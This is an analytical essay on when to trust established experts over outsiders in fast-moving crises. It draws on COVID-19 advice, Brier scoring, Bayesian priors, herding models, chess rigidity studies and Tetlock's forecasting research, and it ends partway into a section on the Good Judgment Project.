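# Expert and outsider judgment in fast-moving technological crises

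## Who counts as an expert or an outsider, and what counts as a good call

In a fast-moving crisis, a government has to decide whose judgment to rely on, usually before anyone can check who is right. It can turn to people with long experience in the field, who are the obvious choice, or to scientists from other fields, amateur modellers and practised forecasters, whose judgments sometimes turn out better. Governments have faced this problem in pandemics, financial crises and earlier technology shocks, and now face it with artificial intelligence.

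On 26 January 2020, in the first weeks of COVID-19, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) urged governments to restrict people's movement early, while little was known about the virus. Four days later the Emergency Committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that the outbreak was an international emergency but did "not recommend any travel or trade restriction" (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations*, 2020). Which side judged better, and how could anyone have told at the time?

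### Standing and competence

An established expert has recognised training, a post or publications in the question's field. An outsider judges the question without that standing, and may be a specialist from another field (such as the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam), a generalist forecaster or a lay analyst. Generalist forecasters answer questions on many subjects. The best known are the superforecasters, whom tournament organisers selected because their earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. NDTV (2021) profiled one lay analyst, Youyang Gu, a 26-year-old data scientist who took up COVID-19 modelling in spring 2020 with no training in medicine or epidemiology.

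The line between experts and outsiders is blurry. Bar-Yam had already written about pandemics in 2016, so one could argue for counting him as an expert. The established experts also disagreed among themselves. Marylouise McLaws, an infection-control specialist who had worked with WHO on the 2003 SARS outbreak, told reporters that WHO was "putting trade and business above health", according to Caixin Global's *Global health emergency decision reflects risk of wider coronavirus spread* (2020).

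These definitions are based on standing, which is visible before the outcome, rather than on competence. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Expertise in this sense is specific to a field and a time, and experts can be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

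Peer ratings of expertise were a poor guide to accuracy in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), in which Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked 123 life scientists in six workshops to rate one another and then answer factual questions. The ratings generally followed years of experience, and participants often made them after introductions of about a minute. In the final round, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 (a negative figure means that higher-status people were more accurate), and none was statistically significant. However, the groups were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant. Five of the six final-round correlations favoured higher-status participants, so they may well have been modestly more accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similarly mixed results among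 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and affiliation made no clear difference to performance, but there was some evidence that people who had published were better calibrated. Both studies mostly compare people within a field, so they do not show how those people would have done against outsiders.

One person can also be both an expert and an outsider on the same problem. An aerosol physicist who comments on infection control in hospitals is an expert on how small particles move through air but an outsider on how wards prevent infection. An infection-control doctor is in the reverse position. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. The dispute over airborne spread of COVID-19 involved such a question. It makes more sense to label a person separately for each question than once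 for a whole crisis.

### Forecasting, settling a technical question, and advising

People arguing about who was right in 2020 often fail to distinguish between forecasting a quantity, settling a technical question, and advising on what to do under uncertainty.

A forecast of a quantity can be checked on a known date. In spring 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle predicted about 60,000 American COVID-19 deaths by August, while modellers at Imperial College London warned of as many as 2 million by the summer. The count at the start of August was about 160,000, and NDTV judged that neither figure was very close. That is fair to the institute's forecast, but the Imperial figure assumed no control measures. Since Americans did change their behaviour, the count does not really test it.

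A technical question, such as whether people without symptoms can pass on the virus, already has a true answer on the day someone asks it. Knowledge of mechanisms and earlier studies helps most in answering it. A person can have plenty of both and still forecast deaths badly, because deaths also depend on politics and public behaviour.

Advice about what to do also requires an estimate of costs and a view of which mistake would be worse. Suppose a travel restriction costs 1 unit and would prevent a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 50 units. The restriction avoids an average loss of 5 units at a cost of 1, so recommending it is good advice. But in nine cases out of ten, no disaster was coming and the adviser looks like an alarmist.

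The two sides in January 2020 were closer on the forecast than on the advice. WHO's committee warned that cases might appear in any country, but it objected to travel restrictions. According to Chatham House's *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?* (2020), WHO held that bans obstruct aid and essential supplies and, in most situations, do little compared with testing, isolation and contact tracing. It did accept that brief restrictions could buy time at the start of an outbreak.

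A good call is an accurate judgment, stated before the outcome and specific enough for others to check. Neither side made one on the point in dispute. Norman and colleagues gave no probabilities or dates, and wrote that inaction would eventually lead to the loss of everything, "if not from this event, then one in the future", so no outcome of this outbreak could have contradicted them. The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they took strong measures to find cases, isolate them and trace contacts. Most countries did not do so in February, so the claim went largely untested.

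Two of the note's authors would reject this test. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that single-number forecasts are the wrong tool for managing risks in which rare extremes dominate the total, and they use the pandemic as their example. This seems right about decisions, and the travel example above relies on similar reasoning. But advisers should still state the chance of, say, more than a million deaths by a given date, because without such forecasts they leave no record that would show whether their judgment is good.

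The later verdict was split too. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the precautionary principle should have governed the response to the early alerts, that February 2020 was a "lost month", and that countries which acted early fared much better. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) lists the failure to impose travel restrictions among the shortcomings the panel found. These findings support the outsiders' case for speed. Yet the panel also found that contact tracing and isolation were key actions in every successful country. WHO's committee had recommended these measures, while Norman and colleagues had said nobody could rely on them to stop a pandemic. Norman and colleagues had mass infection in mind, however, and the panel agreed that tracing often failed where it started late. The successes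 also don't show how much travel restrictions helped, since several of the early responders had built strong outbreak systems after SARS and used many measures at once.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong.

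Forecasts of quantities are often given as ranges, and interval coverage measures how often those ranges contain the true value. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain it nine times in ten. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* reports coverage for the average of three models in England. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained the true value 46% of the time, which is close, but its 90% intervals did so only 76% of the time. The true value therefore fell outside the 90% intervals more than twice as often as it should have.

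Calibration alone is too easy a test of a forecaster. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that a weather forecaster who always states the base rate (how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases) can be calibrated without telling anyone which days will be wet. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

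The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It goes back to work at the US Weather Bureau by Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each question, take the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, while one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or understating their probabilities, because the expected score is lowest when they report the true probability.

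Here are a cautious and a bold forecaster on the same five invented events.

| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Bold forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| D | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| E | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | | 0.17 |

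The bold forecaster wins, despite a bad miss on event E. If event D had also gone the other way, the cautious forecaster would have won, with a score of 0.24 against the bold one's 0.33. That one event can reverse the ranking is a good reason to distrust any reputation based on five events.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the standard split, which shows where the difference comes from: the score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate, here three events in five, which gives 0.24. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Both forecasters leaned the same way on every question, so each gets 0.09. Miscalibration is 0.05 for the cautious forecaster and 0.02 for the bold one. The four events that both thought likely happened three times in four, so 60%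 was too low and 90% was too high. Event C did not happen, so 10% was closer than 40%. Someone with the same hunches who had said 80% for the four likely events and 20% for event C would have scored 0.16, beating both.

Brier scores, where lower is better, are not comparable across different sets of questions, as Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Someone who correctly gives each fair coin toss a 50% chance scores 0.25, while someone who knows only that an event happens one time in ten, and so always says 10%, can expect to score 0.09. An expert who answers hard questions can therefore look worse than an outsider who answers easy ones.

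### Why remembered successes mislead

If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, each has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so on average about one person will. About eleven will get at least nine right. Journalists will interview those eleven and ignore the rest. Forecasters who correctly predicted extreme events in finance may also have been right by chance.

The remedy is to pick the winners first and then test them on new questions, where lucky guessers should fall back to five out of ten. Tournament organisers did something close to this with the superforecasters. They put the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams, and those forecasters became more accurate instead of slipping back towards the average, according to a 2017 passage by Mellers and colleagues cited in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Luck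 alone would not produce that improvement, although working in a strong team may account for some of it.

Hindsight also improves reputations, because people who know the outcome tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was and to remember their own doubts as warnings. Official inquiries are prone to this too. The Independent Panel wrote in 2021 that the threat "should have been clear to all countries" by 30 January 2020. It supported the claim with case counts available on that date, which limits the effect of hindsight, but it did not have to weigh them against false alarms from other years.

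Vague predictions help a reputation in a similar way. Someone who says "This could get very bad" can later claim to have meant a thousand deaths or a million, whichever happened.

Warnings are also hard to score because they can prevent the harm they predict. If a modeller forecasts 100,000 deaths, people stay at home and 20,000 die, the forecast was wrong by a factor of five but may still have been very useful. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, describe this as a feedback loop between epidemic forecasts and behaviour. Forecasters can state a condition, such as "if nothing changes", and be scored only where it held, or they can be asked for a forecast that already allows for how people will respond. Neither method is perfect, and a forecaster who was simply wrong can claim that the warning changed the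 outcome. That claim is credible only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and there is evidence that people changed their behaviour.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing experts with outsiders requires forecasts on the same questions, made on the same date, with a full record that includes the failures, and a simple benchmark to beat. The date matters a great deal in an epidemic, where a forecaster who waits a week has an extra week of data. Scores also depend partly on luck. In Hoessly's simulations, a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 300 events usually scored between 0.144 and 0.190, and one whose forecasts were off by up to 20 percentage points usually scored between 0.156 and 0.203, so the ranges overlapped heavily. When two people answer the same questions, much of that luck affects both of them, which makes the difference between them easier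 to see.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which an American university laboratory ran with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came close to this standard. It archived weekly forecasts of deaths as teams submitted them, and Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models over 79 weeks and 55 places, more than half a million predictions in all. Epidemiology departments, consultants, technology companies and people with no affiliation took part. The evaluation included naive models as benchmarks. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also uses a common one that repeats the last observed value, and a team that cannot beat it has not improved on this simple method, whatever its credentials.

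The evidence also does not support the well-known claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to secret material, by about 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, put the measured advantage at 34.7% over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. But the winning side was a mixed pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. An algorithm weighted and combined their answers, while the analysts traded in a prediction market, where prices stand in for probabilities. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that a strict like-for-like comparison was not possible. According to technicalities and colleagues, the outsiders did about as well as the analysts when they also used a market, and notably worse when their answers were simply averaged. At least part of the gap therefore came from the method of combining answers. In a 2022 search,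 technicalities and colleagues found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%.

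## Theory: when experience should improve judgment and when it should mislead

Crowds of forecasters and crowds of experts are nearly tied overall, but their relative accuracy may differ greatly between kinds of question. Psychologists who study expertise would expect experience to help a lot with some questions, barely help with others, and occasionally make judgment worse.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

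The best-known account of these differences is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had run experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue calls up patterns that the expert has stored from earlier cases, and those patterns supply the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. By taking them through specific incidents, researchers identified the cues the nurses were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

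For experience to improve judgment, the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Burning buildings very probably give such signs before they collapse. Share prices are different, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have moved it. The expert also needs prolonged practice, with quick feedback that leaves little doubt about whether the judgment was right.

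A hospital infection specialist meets both conditions when judging how to control ward outbreaks. These outbreaks are common, and the specialist soon learns whether isolating patients worked. But the specialist may see only one or two new pandemic viruses in a career, and the effects of closing a border take months to appear and are hard to separate from those of other government measures. The specialist's intuition about ward outbreaks therefore deserves much more trust than their intuition about border closures.

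Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule in professional life. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. The danger is that success at one task makes people confident in another. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous.

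Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak but redundant evidence is highly consistent. Kahneman experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After each interview, he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

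Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than a professional, mainly because it applies the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. An outsider using such a formula might therefore match an expert without knowing much about the field. However, the formula needs similar past cases and stable conditions, and a crisis may offer neither.

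Klein thinks that a mark of real expertise is the ability to notice when a case fits no known pattern, as some physicians do with a puzzling patient. Kahneman worries more about professionals who stretch their knowledge to tasks it doesn't fit. Both surely happen, but if professionals recognise unfamiliar cases more often than they overextend their knowledge, experts should be among the first to notice that a crisis is new.

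Good conditions for learning do not guarantee skill either. Collins's course notes on decision making, *Expertise*, describe an experiment in which 72 business students each made 20 bids for a company and saw the result each time. Only five learned that the best bid was zero. Collins concludes that the students failed to learn despite having the right conditions. That may be too harsh. In the usual version of the problem, an accepted bid loses money on average but makes a profit about one time in three, so 20 rounds of noisy feedback are hardly prolonged practice.

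### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could, by feeling patients' tongues. The physician went from bed to bed with unwashed hands, spreading the disease, so the predictions kept coming true. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use the case to show that plentiful feedback can make people confident and wrong.

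A learning environment is kind when the cases someone learned from match the cases that person now has to judge, apart from random error, and wicked when the two sets differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires people based on a test never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. And if the local university lowers its admission standards without the manager noticing, the manager's past experience with its graduates will be misleading.

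When a health agency responds to an alarm and the outbreak dies out, it often cannot tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked. Officials who conclude that most alarms are false may be counting some alarms as false when the response had stopped a real outbreak.

The unnoticed change at the university is a small structural break, a change after which past frequencies no longer describe the system. An environment can change or be noisy without being wicked. People can learn regular changes such as the seasons, and Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind but noisy environment can be harder to predict than some wicked ones. More experience helps with noise, but it may do nothing about a systematic mismatch.

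### Does expertise make people rigid?

Experts might also fail to adapt even when they have evidence of a change. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, calls this cognitive entrenchment, meaning that an expert's mental picture of the field becomes so stable that it is hard to revise. Dane thinks experts can avoid it, because it depends on their surroundings and what they focus on as well as on how much they know. On this view, an epidemiologist who has worked on several very different diseases should be less entrenched than one who has spent thirty years on influenza.

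*Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, by Bilalić and colleagues, tested chess players in a controlled experiment on problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, though, so expertise did not steadily increase rigidity, at least in chess. The experiment used unusual positions in a game whose rules never change, so it does not show how experts would handle a new game.

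Bank boards are closer to the conditions of a crisis. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik predicted that boards with a higher share of career bankers would do worse when fast growth or hard-to-predict markets made decisions uncertain. According to IESE, the business school where Almandoz works, data on more than 1,300 American community banks over 17 years showed that under uncertainty, banks with more experts on the board were more likely to fail. The link may not be causal, because directors were not assigned at random and a bank with risky plans may recruit more bankers to carry them out. The finding also concerns the proportion of experts, and IESE still advises a bank to have at least a couple of experienced bankers on its board.

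### How a domain prior can help or hurt

An expert can be slow to raise the alarm without being rigid. Suppose an expert has followed many reports of alarming new outbreaks, of which about 1 in 100 turned out to be real. The expert's domain prior, the probability assigned before seeing evidence on the case at hand, is 1%. An outsider without that experience starts at 20%. Both then see the same evidence, which is 25 times more likely to appear if an alarm is real than if it is false.

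Bayes' rule tells each of them how far to move. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the alarm is real

The expert's odds rise from 1:99 to 25:99, a probability of 25/124, or about 20%. The outsider's odds rise from 1:4 to 25:4, a probability of 25/29, or about 86%. They give the evidence the same weight, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

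Whether the expert or the outsider is closer to the truth depends on how common real alarms are. Suppose the evidence appears in 50% of real alarms and 2% of false ones. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, then 10,000 alarms include 100 real ones, of which 50 show the evidence, and 9,900 false ones, of which 198 show it. So 50 of the 248 alarms with the evidence are real, and the expert's estimate of 20% is right. If 20 in 100 are real, then 1,000 of the 1,160 alarms with the evidence are real, and the outsider's estimate of 86% is right. In each case, the other forecaster has a much worse Brier score on the alarms that show the evidence.

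| Alarms that are real | Real among those with the evidence | Expert's score (forecast 20%) | Outsider's score (forecast 86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 20 in 100 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

A structural break can move the world from the top row of the table to the bottom one. For instance, more travel or a new kind of laboratory work might make real outbreaks more common while the expert's prior still reflects the old frequency. The change doesn't have to be that large. With these numbers, the outsider scores better once more than about 4 alarms in 100 are real.

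An expert who only keeps a running tally will notice the break very slowly. Suppose 2 of the first 200 alarms were real, and after the break 2 of the next 10 are real. The tally is now 4 out of 210, or 1.9%. But getting two real alarms in ten is about 73 times more likely at the new rate of 20% than at the old rate of 1%. An expert who had given such a break a 5% chance beforehand would now give it about 79%. Allowing some probability that the rate has changed therefore matters more than how much past data the expert has.

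More evidence also narrows the gap between the expert and the outsider. After a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the expert reaches 86%, the level the outsider reached after one. This delay would hardly matter in a slow-moving field, but in an epidemic where cases double every four days, they grow about elevenfold during a two-week wait for the second piece.

But an expert does not need a high probability to justify acting. In the earlier example, a travel restriction costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2%. An expert who puts the chance at 20% and an outsider who puts it at 86% should both recommend it. When experts in that position advise against acting, their low prior does not fully explain why. They must also think the measure costs more or achieves less than the example assumes, or have some other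 reason for holding back.

### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring substantial information of their own. Copying is bad for society but can be rational for a manager who worries about future employers. Because people assume that capable managers tend to see the same things, observers may blame bad luck when several make the same mistake, whereas a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent.

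The same logic applies to advisers. Suppose an adviser privately thinks there is a 60% chance that a threat is real, while every colleague says publicly that it is not. In invented units of reputation, the adviser gains 2 for being right alone and loses 5 for being wrong alone. Being wrong with everyone else loses 1, and being right with them gains nothing. Speaking out then has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, while going along has an expected value of 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6. The adviser therefore goes along, despite thinking that the threat is probably real. With these values, dissent is worthwhile only if the adviser's private probability is above 62.5%.

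Scharfstein and Stein argued that this kind of herding requires capable people's information to be correlated. In a later comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the correlation is necessary only in degenerate cases. Herding could therefore also arise in fields where good experts work from quite different evidence.

Outsiders often face the opposite incentive. A blogger who wrongly predicts disaster loses little, and one who is right when most others are wrong may become famous. These incentives should produce too few warnings from people with a professional reputation to protect and too many from people trying to gain one.

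### Should a non-expert defer?

A minister who hears conflicting advice usually cannot check the science. Philosophers disagree about how far a novice can judge such advice for themselves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five things a novice can use: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings by other experts, signs of bias, and past track records.

Goldman is cautious about judging experts by their arguments. A novice can notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence of greater knowledge, but a polished speaker can give the same impression. Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

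Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they rely on one another. Suppose an expert is 80% likely to believe a claim if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. That expert's support multiplies the odds on the claim by 4. Support from a second, independent expert of the same quality multiplies them by another 4, for a total of 16. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the total stays at 4, however many such followers there are. Goldman's examples are a guru's disciples and people who repeat a rumour, but reputational herding can have the same effect among well-qualified advisers, so a unanimous committee may contain only two or three independent opinions.

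Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because questions that only experts can answer today often become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. In a crisis, a government can likewise compare last month's forecasts with this month's figures. This helps much less in the first weeks, or when the event has few precedents.

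*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up the search for a solution. It agrees with Goldman that novices who try to settle the technical question themselves are very unlikely to succeed, since training gives the experts a significant edge. Ballantyne's work on epistemic trespassing extends the warning to experts in other fields. Knowledge of one field can leave them unaware of what they lack in another, so they should lower their confidence unless they have good reason to think their skills transfer. This seems right for a physicist who dismisses all of hospital infection control, but less so for one who corrects a mistake about how droplets move.

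Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues against deferring to experts, on the grounds that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that they are prone to much the same biases. This goes too far as a general claim. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review that found real expertise among test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists. Mizrahi's argument is much stronger for long-range forecasts, where experienced political experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

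Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that outsiders can sometimes tell where a consensus is weak by looking at incentives. If anyone who spotted an error could profit by correcting it, as in the stock market, outsiders should not expect to find one. Errors can survive where the people in charge gain little from being right and nobody else can act on better information. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy some economists considered much too tight. He sided with them and cited Japan's improved growth after the bank loosened policy in 2013 as support.

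The argument is useful, but it gives outsiders only limited support. Bad incentives mean that a consensus could be wrong, but they are not evidence that a particular critic is right. Judging a profession's incentives from outside is also difficult and provides little feedback. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of economists, which is closer to Goldman's problem than to outperforming a whole field alone. Yudkowsky urges readers to test their judgment with bets and experiments, and a record of such tests would be the best answer to these objections.

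### What the theories predict

These accounts make predictions that could fail:

- If Kahneman and Klein are right, experts should have their largest advantage on technical questions and short-range forecasts in familiar conditions, and little or none on long-range forecasts of rare events. Confidence should be a poor guide to who is right.
- If domain priors explain experts' mistakes, those mistakes should lean towards what used to be normal. Experts should underestimate change after a structural break and beat outsiders in ordinary years, when most alarms are false. Errors scattered equally in both directions would count against this explanation, and the scored forecasts of AI progress offer one test.
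- A low prior and entrenchment both make experts slow, but in different ways. An expert with a low prior moves as far as the evidence warrants. An entrenched expert moves less than that, which laboratory tests of updating can detect.
- If reputational herding is common, experts should disagree more in private than in public, and some should act on beliefs that they don't voice. Anonymous forecasts should also be more varied than signed ones.
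- If Yudkowsky is right, outsiders who beat a consensus should do so mainly where insiders had little to gain from correcting it. Successes spread evenly across fields would look more like luck.

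## Experiments and tournaments: which forecasting habits go with accuracy

We would expect entrenched experts to revise their views less than the evidence warrants, but this is hard to check in real cases because nobody knows exactly how much revision is warranted. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) avoided this problem by using draws of coloured balls, for which Bayes' rule gives the correct answer after every draw.

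### Reacting to signs of change

A computer drew balls from a red urn, which held mostly red balls, or a blue urn, which held mostly blue ones. Every round began with the red urn. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching to the blue urn for the rest of the round. Participants knew this chance and the mix in each urn, and they saw the colour of each ball but not which urn it came from. In the first experiment, the chance of a switch ranged from 2% (a stable setting) to 20% (an unstable one), and the mix ranged from 60:40 (each ball a noisy signal of the urn in use) to 90:10 (a clear one).

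If the first ball is blue, the odds of a switch rise from 2:98 to 3:98 in the most stable and noisy setting, a probability of about 3%. In the most unstable and clear setting, they rise from 20:80 to 180:80, or about 69%.

People took too little account of this. In the first experiment, 40 participants at the University of Chicago gave a probability after each draw. After a blue ball they typically raised it by about 8 percentage points, when the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 16. The gap was widest in the least stable and least noisy setting, where they moved 12 points instead of 23. As a share of the correct change, however, the shortfall was at least as large in the most stable and noisiest setting (2 points instead of 6), so the other two experiments are more convincing.

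In the second experiment, Massey and Wu picked sequences for which the correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting, so people who used the settings properly would have given similar answers throughout. The students tended to guess too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, clear ones, and 29 of the 32 mostly followed this pattern. In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have changed their prediction to blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. On average, they changed at 90% in the most unstable and clear setting and at 11% in the most stable and noisy one.

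Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them, and too little to how reliable such signals are or how often the system changes. They call this system neglect. If the finding carries over to real crises, people will react too slowly when conditions change fast and the data are good, and will raise false alarms in stable periods with poor data.

The participants had no theory or career to defend, so a professional's slow reaction is not enough to show entrenchment or herding. Outsiders may well be slow for the same reason as professionals. In the first experiment, participants learned after each round whether a switch had happened, which helped in the first few rounds but made little further difference. An established expert probably knows better than an outsider how reliable a case count or a price signal is, but these participants underused such knowledge even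 when it was on the screen.

### When a familiar answer gets in the way

Bilalić and colleagues' *Inflexibility of Experts*, the chess study discussed earlier, tested players within their own field. In its first experiment, the players looked for the shortest way to win. A famous pattern called smothered mate took five moves, and a less familiar solution took three. All of the players saw smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Every grandmaster found the three-move solution, as did half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the lowest rank in the group. When the experimenters moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the short solution found it.

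The players who missed the short solution had searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. A later study of eye movements, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), suggests that the first idea drew players' attention towards information that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives.

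Other strong players underestimated the effect. Twelve of them saw both solutions and predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. A panel of colleagues may therefore be bad at judging when a familiar idea is blocking a better one.

The third experiment comes closest to a crisis in which an old rule stops working. It tested twelve specialists in one line of play, who all knew a standard plan and a detail of the position that normally ruins it. In the final problem the detail was present, but other changes had made the plan sound again. Four of the five grandmasters worked this out, and none of the other seven players did.

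Bilalić and colleagues think that grandmasters find better solutions largely because they know more positions in finer detail, so their greater flexibility need not be a separate talent. Few people who advise governments in a crisis can have had practice like a grandmaster's, with thousands of games and a clear result each time. Many may be closer to the candidate masters, who know enough to have a standard answer but not enough to find a better one.

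### Tetlock's political experts

Political scientists seem to get stuck in a similar way. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts kept their theories when events went against them and discounted the evidence. Bilalić and colleagues compare the chess players with these experts.

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, according to *The guessing game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about his book. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, which he compared with forecasts from simple statistical procedures and from non-experts, according to a 2007 review of the book in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Experts usually rated the chances of three outcomes. Collins's notes on the book give the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Some forecasts covered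 up to five years. In 1988, experts judged whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev.

The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. They were also seriously overconfident, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

Tetlock's book mainly compared specialists with doctorates to other people with doctorates who were answering outside their own area, according to a check by technicalities and colleagues. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" and defined the word only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Collins likewise writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts forecast badly but other people do worse. The main comparison suggests that knowing a particular country or subject adds little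 to long-range political forecasts once someone has a good general training. People often summarise the book as showing that political experts forecast no better than newspaper readers, which is misleading because the dilettantes were far better educated than a typical newspaper reader.

How the experts thought made more difference to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate. According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, this was true of both short-term and long-term forecasts, and of both experts and dilettantes, although even the most fox-like experts were far less accurate than formal statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially poorly when making long-term forecasts in their own field.

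CXO Advisory's summary attributes much of the hedgehogs' inaccuracy to predicting too much change. Foxes more often expected modest change or none, which is right in most years but would be less accurate in the years that matter most to a government in a crisis. Tetlock also did not assign the experts' thinking styles, so the study cannot show that teaching hedgehogs to think like foxes would improve their forecasts.

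### What training and teamwork changed

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, did assign people at random. It was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began running in 2011. Thousands of volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, gave probabilities for events such as a nuclear test by North Korea or the resignation of Silvio Berlusconi.

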